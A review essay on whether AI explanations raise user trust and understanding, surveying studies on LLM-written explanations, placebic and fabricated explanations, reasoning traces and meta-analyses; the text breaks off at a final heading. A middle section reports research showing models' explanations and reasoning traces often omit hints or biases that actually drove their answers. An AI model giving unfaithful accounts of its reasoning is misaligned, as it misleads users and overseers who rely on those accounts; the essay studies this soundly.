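Charts of Shapley values are hard to read, but a language model can explain them in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how such explanations affect readers. They recruited 128 people in August 2026 and showed them charts that explained seven predictive models, including one that estimated patients' risk of death and one that looked for faults in circuit boards. Each participant saw every chart twice, once alone and once beside an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the predictive model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

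The written explanations raised the average understanding rating by 0.351 points and the trust rating by 0.255. An earlier study with 63 people and explanations from an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar results.

Truss and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. People whose understanding rating rose by a point more than other people's tended to raise their trust rating by 0.682 points more. Multiplying this by the average rise in understanding gives

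0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239,

which is nearly all of the 0.255-point rise in trust. The remaining 0.016 was too small to distinguish from zero. In the statistical sense, felt understanding mediated the effect of the explanations on trust.

Truss and colleagues measured understanding by how strongly people agreed with one statement about themselves. Participants didn't have to predict what a model would do or find a mistake in its output, so the study doesn't show that anyone understood the models better. The researchers acknowledge that their results are consistent with the text either helping people understand the charts or giving them an "illusion" of understanding. They recommend that developers also use comprehension checks and error-detection tasks, especially when the stakes are high.

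The mediation analysis can't show which of these possibilities is correct. The researchers controlled who saw the text and when, but not how well people felt they understood the model. If a clear, friendly paragraph simply gave readers a better impression of the model, they would rate both their understanding and their trust higher, and the analysis would make it look as if feeling that they understood the model had raised their trust.

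Some of the text also gave people reasons to trust a model without telling them how it worked. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its explanation of the circuit-board model reported that inspectors who used the charts found 93% of defects, up from 82%. A reader could sensibly trust the model more after learning this, but she would know no more about how it finds a fault. The circuit-board model nevertheless had the largest rise in rated understanding of the seven, at 0.528 points. (Its chart was also one of the hardest to understand alone, which left more room for improvement.)

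GPT-5.6 Sol worked from the charts and some background information, and did not examine the models. If the chart or the text is wrong, the explanation can give a reader a false picture while making her feel that she understands.

### Empty and made-up explanations

If felt understanding can rise without actual understanding, an explanation that contains no information might work too. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let them go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which was already obvious. This empty reason didn't help when the researcher had 20 pages to copy.

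Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. One empty explanation read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real one described how the app would use the details to work out a person's calorie needs.

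Only two of the ten people who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. Empty explanations also made people feel that they understood how the app processed the data. Eight people who got them agreed that they had understood this, compared with six who got real explanations. However, four of those six agreed strongly, and none of the eight did.

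The explanations also seemed to affect what people did. Participants were planning meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The explanations themselves may not have caused this, because both versions with explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result.

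The study is only suggestive, because each group had just ten people, all with a background in IT. Choosing someone else's lunch is also a low-stakes decision, and people may look harder at reasons when more is at stake, if Langer's result with 20 pages carries over. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) describes a larger experiment, in which 162 people used an unreliable system on a task that is hard for people to judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust significantly higher than those who saw only the predictions.

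An explanation can also be detailed and have no connection to the system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw explanations. To produce these, the researchers picked a random line from each song's lyrics and told ChatGPT to write as if that line had mattered most to the prediction. For one Austrian song, ChatGPT wrote that the line suggested determination in the face of adversity and would appeal to many people.

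People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI and more critical of its performance, yet they reported more trust in it than people who saw no explanations. Only 31 participants filled in the trust questionnaire, so the trust result may not hold up in a larger sample. If it does, researchers could conclude that the made-up explanations had worked or backfired, depending on whether they measured only reported trust or only behavior.

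Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Truss and colleagues, for instance, could have added a third version with fluent but uninformative text to test how much of the rise in both ratings came from the information.

### Whether an explanation is faithful

Spillner and colleagues' explanations were plausible but not faithful, because the lines cited in them had played no part in the predictions. Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility for themselves, but they usually can't tell whether it is faithful.

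The problem also arises when nobody intends to mislead. If the tenant asks a chatbot to explain its answer about the carpet, it writes the explanation the same way it wrote the answer, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. It doesn't look up a record of the calculations behind the answer. The explanation may match those calculations, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Researchers can test this by changing the question:

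1. They ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding that the landlord feels sure he may keep the money.
3. If the answer switches to agree with the landlord, his opinion probably influenced it.
4. They check whether the explanation mentions his opinion.

They have to repeat this over many questions, because a model's answers also vary by chance. The test can show that an explanation left out something important, but it can't prove that one is complete, because the explanation might omit an influence that nobody thought to test.

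Miles Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They either suggested a wrong answer to the model or gave it worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). These changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

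One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". The model normally answered yes, with the explanation that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When given examples in which the answer was always (A), it answered (A), "implausible", with the explanation that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. A reader who knew little about football might well have found either explanation convincing.

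A model's reasoning trace can leave out what influenced its answer, even though the model writes the trace before answering. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length isn't a sign that it is faithful.

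These models are now old, and the hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything about them. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried more complicated hints. When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, its trace nearly always showed that it had used the hint. A reader can therefore rely more on a trace when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. On an easy question, such as whether a landlord may charge for an old carpet, the trace is weaker evidence of what led to the answer.

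An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If the chatbot tells the tenant that landlords must pay for ordinary wear, she can check whether that is true. If it is, it supports her case even if it didn't influence the chatbot's answer. But she can't safely use the explanation to predict the chatbot's other answers. She might conclude that it decides by the age of the carpet, when it would have given the opposite answer if she had mentioned that her landlord disagreed.

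### Whether people who know more about AI trust it more

A user who knew about these tests might read explanations more sceptically. But many people expect knowledge of AI to make it more attractive. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 301 people online whether those who know more about AI want to use it more, and 64% thought so. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

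In most of their seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI tended to be less keen on using it. In one, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how much they would use a chatbot to write their assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). Students who got ten more questions right gave ratings half a point lower on average. In a comparison of 27 countries, people also tended to be less keen on AI in countries with more AI expertise.

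The researchers think AI seems more magical to people who know less about it. Someone who doesn't know how a program could write a love poem may feel awe when it does, and want to use it. The measurements fit this account, but the researchers did not change how much anyone knew about AI, so they can't show that learning about it makes people less keen to use it.

Receptivity, meaning how inclined people are to use AI, also differs from trust. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores were somewhat more interested in AI products, even though they thought AI less capable and feared its effects on humanity more.

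Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed one of the seven studies, in which 401 people had reported how often they used five kinds of AI tool. He found the same overall pattern, but it came mostly from image generators, website builders, health apps and productivity tools. His model predicted that the probability of never having used a given one of these tools would rise from 50% among people with very low scores to 82% among those with very high scores. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The link for writing assistants became stronger and statistically significant when he adjusted for the same personal characteristics as Tully and colleagues had, so it may be real, but the evidence for it depends on the choice of analysis.

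Careless answers could explain part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and will also seem to have used tools that most people have never tried. The participants passed an attention check at the start, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

By contrast, *The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* reports that students who knew more about AI tended to find it more useful, partly because they felt less anxious about it. Differences in measurement may explain some of the conflict. Tully and colleagues point out that earlier measures of AI knowledge mostly recorded how much people *believed* they knew. People who feel they understand AI may be happy to use it, while those who do well on a test may be more cautious. Researchers who measure only felt understanding or only tested understanding could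 mistake one for the other.

Knowledge may also change which uses of AI people accept, without making them more or less trusting overall. *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, a study of TikTok users, found that labelling a video as AI-generated reduced trust in its content more among people who knew more about AI. In Tully and colleagues' last study, people with higher scores were less keen to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as emotion or humour, but keener to use it for tasks that don't. This looks a little like calibrated trust, but the researchers recorded only whether people preferred an AI or a human for each task, and did not test which would have done it better.

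## Whether explanations raise trust

Knowing more about AI in general doesn't reliably make people trust it more. An explanation is more specific because it gives the user reasons for a particular output. Across many studies, people tend to trust a system slightly more when it is more explainable, but the strength of this link varies so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one system. In some experiments explanations raised trust considerably, and in others they had little or no effect. In one, a short explanation raised trust, but a longer one seemed to erase the gain.

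### The average of 90 studies

Atf and Lewis pooled the results of 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 in a meta-analysis and estimated a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it. A correlation can run from −1 to 1, and is 0 when two things do not rise or fall together.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other:

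0.196² ≈ 0.038.

Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. The other 96% is associated with everything else, such as how accurate the system seems and how trusting the user is. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people who find a system more explainable than the typical user does will also trust it more than the typical user does. With no link between the two, the number would be 50.

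The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.174 to 0.218. These are roughly the values of the average that fit the data well, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the link. But the interval describes only the average, and results varied between studies. Some variation is expected by chance, even among studies of exactly the same thing, because each one recruits different people. Atf and Lewis found heterogeneity of about 78%, meaning that more than three-quarters of the variation seems to come from real differences between the studies rather than from this kind of chance.

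Atf and Lewis put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which makes their standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within

0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095,

or between 0.01 and 0.38. A developer who adds explanations to a new product might find practically no link with trust, or one nearly twice as strong as the average.

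Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. By a common convention 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, so "weak" is closer. (They also give the figure as 0.194 at one point, a difference too small to matter.)

### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) describes a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust an AI system if they found its results explainable. This correlation does not show that explanations cause trust, because a physician who simply liked the system might have rated it highly on both.

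Trust could also make people pay more attention to explanations. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI's help. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations somewhat more often, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Most of the 90 studies used questionnaires, so the correlation is mainly with how much people say they trust a system. It may not hold for how often they act on its advice.

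It is also unclear what some of the studies contributed. Atf and Lewis excluded "qualitative and mixed studies that did not report statistical indicators", yet they list 30 of their 90 studies as based on interviews and observation. Those 30 may have reported statistics, but interviews seldom produce data that a researcher can convert into a correlation.

Few of the studies involved generative AI. An older system might give a doctor a risk score and a chart of the factors behind it, and she could easily ignore the chart. A chatbot usually puts its answer and its reasons in the same fluent paragraph, so users can hardly read one without the other. The average effect of explanations on trust in older systems may therefore not apply to chatbots.

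### Three ways to explain a grade

Researchers can test whether explanations raise trust by randomly choosing who gets one. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, did this in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades to account for differences in how harshly and accurately students graded.

The idea came from an earlier class, in which students complained that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, and this reassured them. When the instructor announced both the original and adjusted grades, the students were upset again.

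Kizilcec showed 103 learners one of three messages. The shortest gave the grade and said it came from their peers. The second added that a statistical procedure had corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy. The longest also listed the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them. The learners had already graded their own essays, so Kizilcec knew who had expected a grade more than two points higher. They answered four questions, which he averaged into a trust score:

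| Average trust, from 0 to 6 | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all 103 learners, the choice of message made no significant difference to trust. It seemed to matter only to disappointed learners, who trusted the system much less than the others did when they received the shortest message. This gap disappeared when the message explained the procedure, but returned when it also showed the peer grades.

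Kizilcec suggests that learners who got the grade they expected had little reason to read the message closely. He offers two explanations for the effect of the longest message. It may have confused people, since those who read it rated their understanding lower than those who read only about the procedure did. It may also have drawn their attention away from a fair procedure and back to a disappointing result.

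The second message mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have understood. It may have worked mainly by assuring them that someone had dealt with harsh graders. If so, it resembles the meal-planning app's empty explanations, which also raised trust.

These results are fragile. Each average comes from about 17 learners, because the 103 learners were split into six groups. For each message, Kizilcec tested whether disappointed and satisfied learners differed in trust, but he did not report directly testing whether disappointed learners trusted the system more with the second message than with the first. One of his four questions also asked how well learners understood the grading, so the score measures both trust and how well learners felt they understood.

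He concludes that designers should provide "not too little and not too much" transparency. But only the longest message showed learners their individual grades, so a longer account of the procedure without the grades might have done no harm.

### Explanations compared with a track record

Users can also decide how far to trust a system by seeing how often it is right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of feedback with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people recruited online. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their estimate.

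Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most, either to its predictions in general or to its prediction for that couple. Half the groups also received outcome feedback, learning after each case what the couple had actually done.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI, a quantity called the *weight of advice*. Suppose someone first gives a couple a 30% chance, sees that the AI predicts 70%, and changes her estimate to 50%. Her weight of advice is

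(50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5.

It would be 0 if she ignored the AI and 1 if she adopted its prediction. Ahn and colleagues call this behavioural trust, though it is really a measure of reliance. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Effect on weight of advice | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
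| Chart of factors in general | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Chart of factors for this couple | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Feedback clearly increased reliance. All four estimates of the charts' effect were positive but small, and only one was statistically significant. The evidence for that one depended on which cases of near-agreement the researchers excluded. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large effect of these charts, but a small effect remains quite possible.

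Feedback probably raised trust because this AI was accurate. It was right about 79% of the time, and Ahn and colleagues had chosen a task on which AI does better than people. Feedback about an inaccurate system should make people rely on it less.

Feedback also led people to move their guesses past the AI's prediction more often (21% of cases, up from 8% without feedback) and away from it more often (7%, up from 3%). People who followed the AI and then saw that their own first guess had been better often went against its advice afterwards. As a result, accuracy improved less than reliance did.

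The participants had little at stake beyond a bonus of up to $5, and an explanation more helpful than a bar chart might have worked better. Feedback is also hard to get outside an experiment. The tenant may never learn whether the chatbot was right about her carpet unless her landlord pursues the dispute.

### Loans and computer code

Some experiments have found much larger effects. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people reviewed loan applications with advice from an AI. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of the most important factors, 3.87 with more detailed explanations, and 4.22 when participants could question the system about its decisions.

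The lowest and highest averages differ by about 1.8 standard deviations, while Atf and Lewis's average correlation is equivalent to a difference of only about 0.4 between two groups of equal size. Explanations that people can question may well be better than a chart, but the experiment split just 15 participants among four versions, so one enthusiast can change a group's average a lot. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate effects, because only a large difference will reach statistical significance.

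Sunny also describes the method inconsistently, giving the number of applications as five in one place and 15 in another, and calling the trust scale both five-point and seven-point. Sunny calls the results exploratory, which seems right.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) provides somewhat stronger evidence. Its 34 participants each tried three versions of an AI system that checks computer code for problems. Their average trust rating was 3.99 with full explanations, 3.77 with an intermediate version, and 3.41 with few or no explanations. Because everyone tried all three versions, differences between people don't affect the comparison. However, participants who see every version can often guess which one the researchers expect them to prefer.

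### House prices and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the system to give a different answer. For example, a seller might learn that a model would have estimated the price of her house at €50,000 less if it had 95 square metres of living space instead of 110. This is a point counterfactual, because it gives a single alternative. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

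Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared both kinds with a list of important factors and with no explanation. They assigned each of 236 online workers to one of these four groups, then took them through three stages:

1. Participants saw 20 houses with the AI's prediction and any explanation, and estimated each price. They then learned the true price.
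2. They estimated the price of 20 more houses and guessed what the AI would predict. They then saw the true price, the AI's prediction and any explanation.
3. For each of 30 further houses, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

In the third stage, when participants could see all ten facts about a house, those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect. When the researchers hid three of the facts, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and explanations made no significant difference. People who lack information may feel they have to use the AI, whether or not anyone has explained it to them.

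Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation. Interval explanations did significantly better than no explanation, while the other two narrowly or clearly failed to, but this isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion that interval explanations are superior.

The people who saw intervals relied on the AI more, but they were not measurably better at guessing its predictions in the second stage. By the third stage, all participants had compared 40 of its predictions with the true prices. If a track record affects reliance as much as it did in the speed-dating experiments, the explanations may have had little further effect on it. The researchers tested only one model, so they can't tell whether people would have relied less on a worse one.

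### Pooled analyses from 2026

The closest thing to an update of Atf and Lewis's estimate is a meta-analysis of how well people perform. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people chose between answers. In comparisons with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to an AI's advice improved their decisions by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

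Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers had not explained how they assigned people to groups. The improvement was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Research on trust could have the same problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies of whether explanations made clinicians trust AI more, and rated all ten as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

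Haag's result neither confirms nor contradicts Atf and Lewis's, because people can trust a system more without making better decisions. Both averages are small. If both are roughly right, explanations are linked more strongly to trust than to performance, which would be worrying for anyone who uses explanations to improve decisions.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 20 papers on explanations without pooling their results. The results were again mixed. In several papers, explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when a heatmap showed which parts of an image had influenced the AI's output. In others, explanations slowed people down or did not improve trust, and several kinds at once took more mental effort.

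### Why the results differ

Results can vary even within one profession. Of the ten studies of clinicians, five found that explanations raised trust and three found no effect. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust depending on their form.

Users' expectations probably explain some of this variation. In Kizilcec's experiment, only people who received an unwelcome result seemed to respond to an explanation. Researchers who mostly show participants outputs those participants already agree with may therefore find no effect. Kizilcec points out that earlier researchers had rarely accounted for users' expectations.

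An explanation can also expose a mistake. Suppose that a sensible explanation raises a user's trust by one point, and that an explanation which reveals an error lowers it by two. If the chatbot gets 80% of its answers right and its explanations expose every error, the average change in trust is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4.

If it gets only half of them right, the average change is

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

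If explanations reliably exposed errors, the same kind of explanation would raise trust in one experiment and lower it in another, and it would be working as intended in both. Real explanations often fail to expose errors, so researchers need to test separately whether people place the added trust in the right answers.

Expertise seems to matter, but studies differ on how. In Sunny's small experiment, providing explanations had the most influence on people who knew little about AI. Truss and colleagues found larger gains in trust among frequent users of AI and people with more education. These results may not conflict, because using AI often is different from knowing how it works. Knowledge of the subject is different from both. In one of the studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, 223 physicians examined X-rays on which the AI had marked the areas of interest. The marks did not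 meaningfully affect trust among radiologists or other physicians, but they helped the other physicians diagnose more accurately.

Busy experts may skip explanations. In another clinician study, doctors and pharmacists ignored explanations that seemed redundant or too complicated, or that would have delayed a decision. Some read them only to confirm what they already thought.

People may also read explanations more carefully when a mistake would harm them. Kizilcec's learners needed good grades to earn a certificate, while the speed-dating predictions had no effect on participants' own love lives. But the evidence for this is thin, because these experiments differed in many other ways and none varied the stakes while keeping everything else the same.

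Researchers measure different things and call them all trust. Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's prediction, and Röber and colleagues counted how often people let the AI decide. Sunny asked people how strongly they agreed with statements about the AI, such as that it worked well or that its outputs were predictable. One team that studied radiologists used the radiologists' confidence in their own decisions as a stand-in for trust in the AI.

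People's reported trust in an AI only partly matches how much they rely on it. *Show me the evidence* found a correlation of 0.425 between reported trust and how often people followed the AI's advice. Squaring this shows that reported trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in reliance. An explanation could therefore raise questionnaire scores noticeably while hardly changing what people do.

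## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Explanations seem to raise trust a little on average, but users benefit only if they place the extra trust in right answers. Researchers can test this by comparing how often people accept an AI's right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation. In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. In others, they helped people catch errors, mostly when an explanation made the answer easier to check than to work out alone.

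Suppose people accept 70% of a chatbot's right answers to yes-or-no questions and 50% of its wrong ones, and explanations raise both figures by ten points. They are no better than before at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if the chatbot is right 80% of the time, their decisions improve anyway, because most of the extra answers they accept are right:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 percentage points.

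If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same explanations make participants' decisions two points worse. A researcher who measures only final accuracy can therefore mistake persuasion for better judgement, especially when the AI is more accurate than the participants.

### Explanations that persuade either way

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI was more accurate on its own. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 87%. People would have done better by copying every answer, so the explanations may have helped only by persuading them to copy more.

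Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Everyone who worked with it saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a sentence or two supporting the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

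On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not measurably improve their results further. On beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

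Book reviews were an exception, because explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to recognise. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious AI mistakes may have taught them to be careful.

The researchers also tried showing the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

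Later studies found a similar imbalance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning significantly increased overreliance when people made decisions about tutoring, while highlighting did not. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used questions where an AI had low confidence, showing people its top two answers made them more accurate when the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong.

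### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of text that language models now give their users. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not check the answer themselves. They therefore recruited high-school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025 whose full reasoning traces are public. Each participant judged eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

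- the answer alone
- the answer and the full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace
- the answer and an explanation of why it was right, which a different model wrote afterwards
- the answer, with reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

Their main measure is *false trust*, the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. If someone accepts five answers and two are wrong, their false trust is 40%. Despite its name, it measures how people judge answers, not their willingness to depend on the AI. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted all of them would score 50%, as would, on average, someone who accepted answers at random.

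| | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures, the people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust. In a footnote, the researchers say these participants knew too little to judge an answer without help. But they had chosen people with limited knowledge for every group, so the other groups most likely had less false trust because the extra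 text helped them.

A second set of results makes this clearer. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that were right, so it should equal 100% minus false trust, although the published figures differ slightly. *Recall* is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

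For the reasoning trace, this is

0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579 ≈ 0.55.

The last column of the table applies the same formula to every group:

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy of judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% |
| Summary of trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% |
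| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% |

The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points compared with the answer alone, and acceptance of wrong ones by only two. When Palod and colleagues counted the accepted wrong answers directly, the trace made almost no difference (54.0%, against 54.2% with the answer alone). The one-sided explanation fits their description better because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five points, though it also raised acceptance of right ones by 14.

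People who read arguments for and against an answer were the least likely to accept wrong answers, but they also rejected more right answers than people who read the trace, so they made no more correct judgements overall. Which format is better depends partly on how often the AI is wrong, and most people would stop using a chatbot that was wrong half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment, about 73% of their judgements would be correct with the trace, 66% with arguments on both sides and 60% with the answer alone. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a more accurate model.

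The sample is too small to settle much. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so a difference of less than about 13 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The trace's effect on right answers is only just larger than this, and the effect of two-sided arguments on wrong answers is not. The gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 8 points with the answer alone and 21 points with either the trace or two-sided arguments, but the margin of error on that 13-point improvement is about 19 points. These calculations also treat every judgement as independent, although each person made eight. The study therefore can't show that traces are uninformative, or that two-sided arguments are better.

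Participants also reported whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided explanation, even though a different model had written it afterwards, and 57% of the time for the actual reasoning trace. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). A confusing trace may have served as a warning, perhaps because questions that are hard for the model tend to produce both muddled traces and wrong answers.

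### Flaws that readers miss

An explanation can expose a wrong answer only if readers notice the explanation's flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people a picture and short description of a social situation, along with an AI's step-by-step moral judgement of it. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had deliberately left out a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

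| | Reported an error | Agreement, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and invented claims, but not missing steps. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing sentences, but has to know what belongs in an argument to notice a missing step. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six AI models.

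They conclude that people often trust an AI because they agree with its verdict, even when its reasoning is flawed. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82). But contradictions and invented details lowered average trust by about a point, so people did care about the reasoning when its flaws were easy to see. Participants who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who reported an error rated it at 1.99. Noticing the error probably caused some of this difference, though people who distrust AI may also look harder for errors.

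The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" in another. People reported errors 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged and 40.5% when it was confident, while their trust hardly changed. These percentages seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, since the reporting rates for the three kinds of flaw average 58%. A confident tone may therefore have partly made people less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one. But the drop was largest for missing steps, so the confident tone probably also led people to miss some real errors.

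People who use AI in everyday life may miss more mistakes than these participants did, because nobody asks them whether there is one. The study measured whether people notice bad reasoning, which is different from noticing a wrong answer. An AI can reach a sensible verdict through a bad argument, and many moral questions have no agreed answer to check the verdict against.

### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

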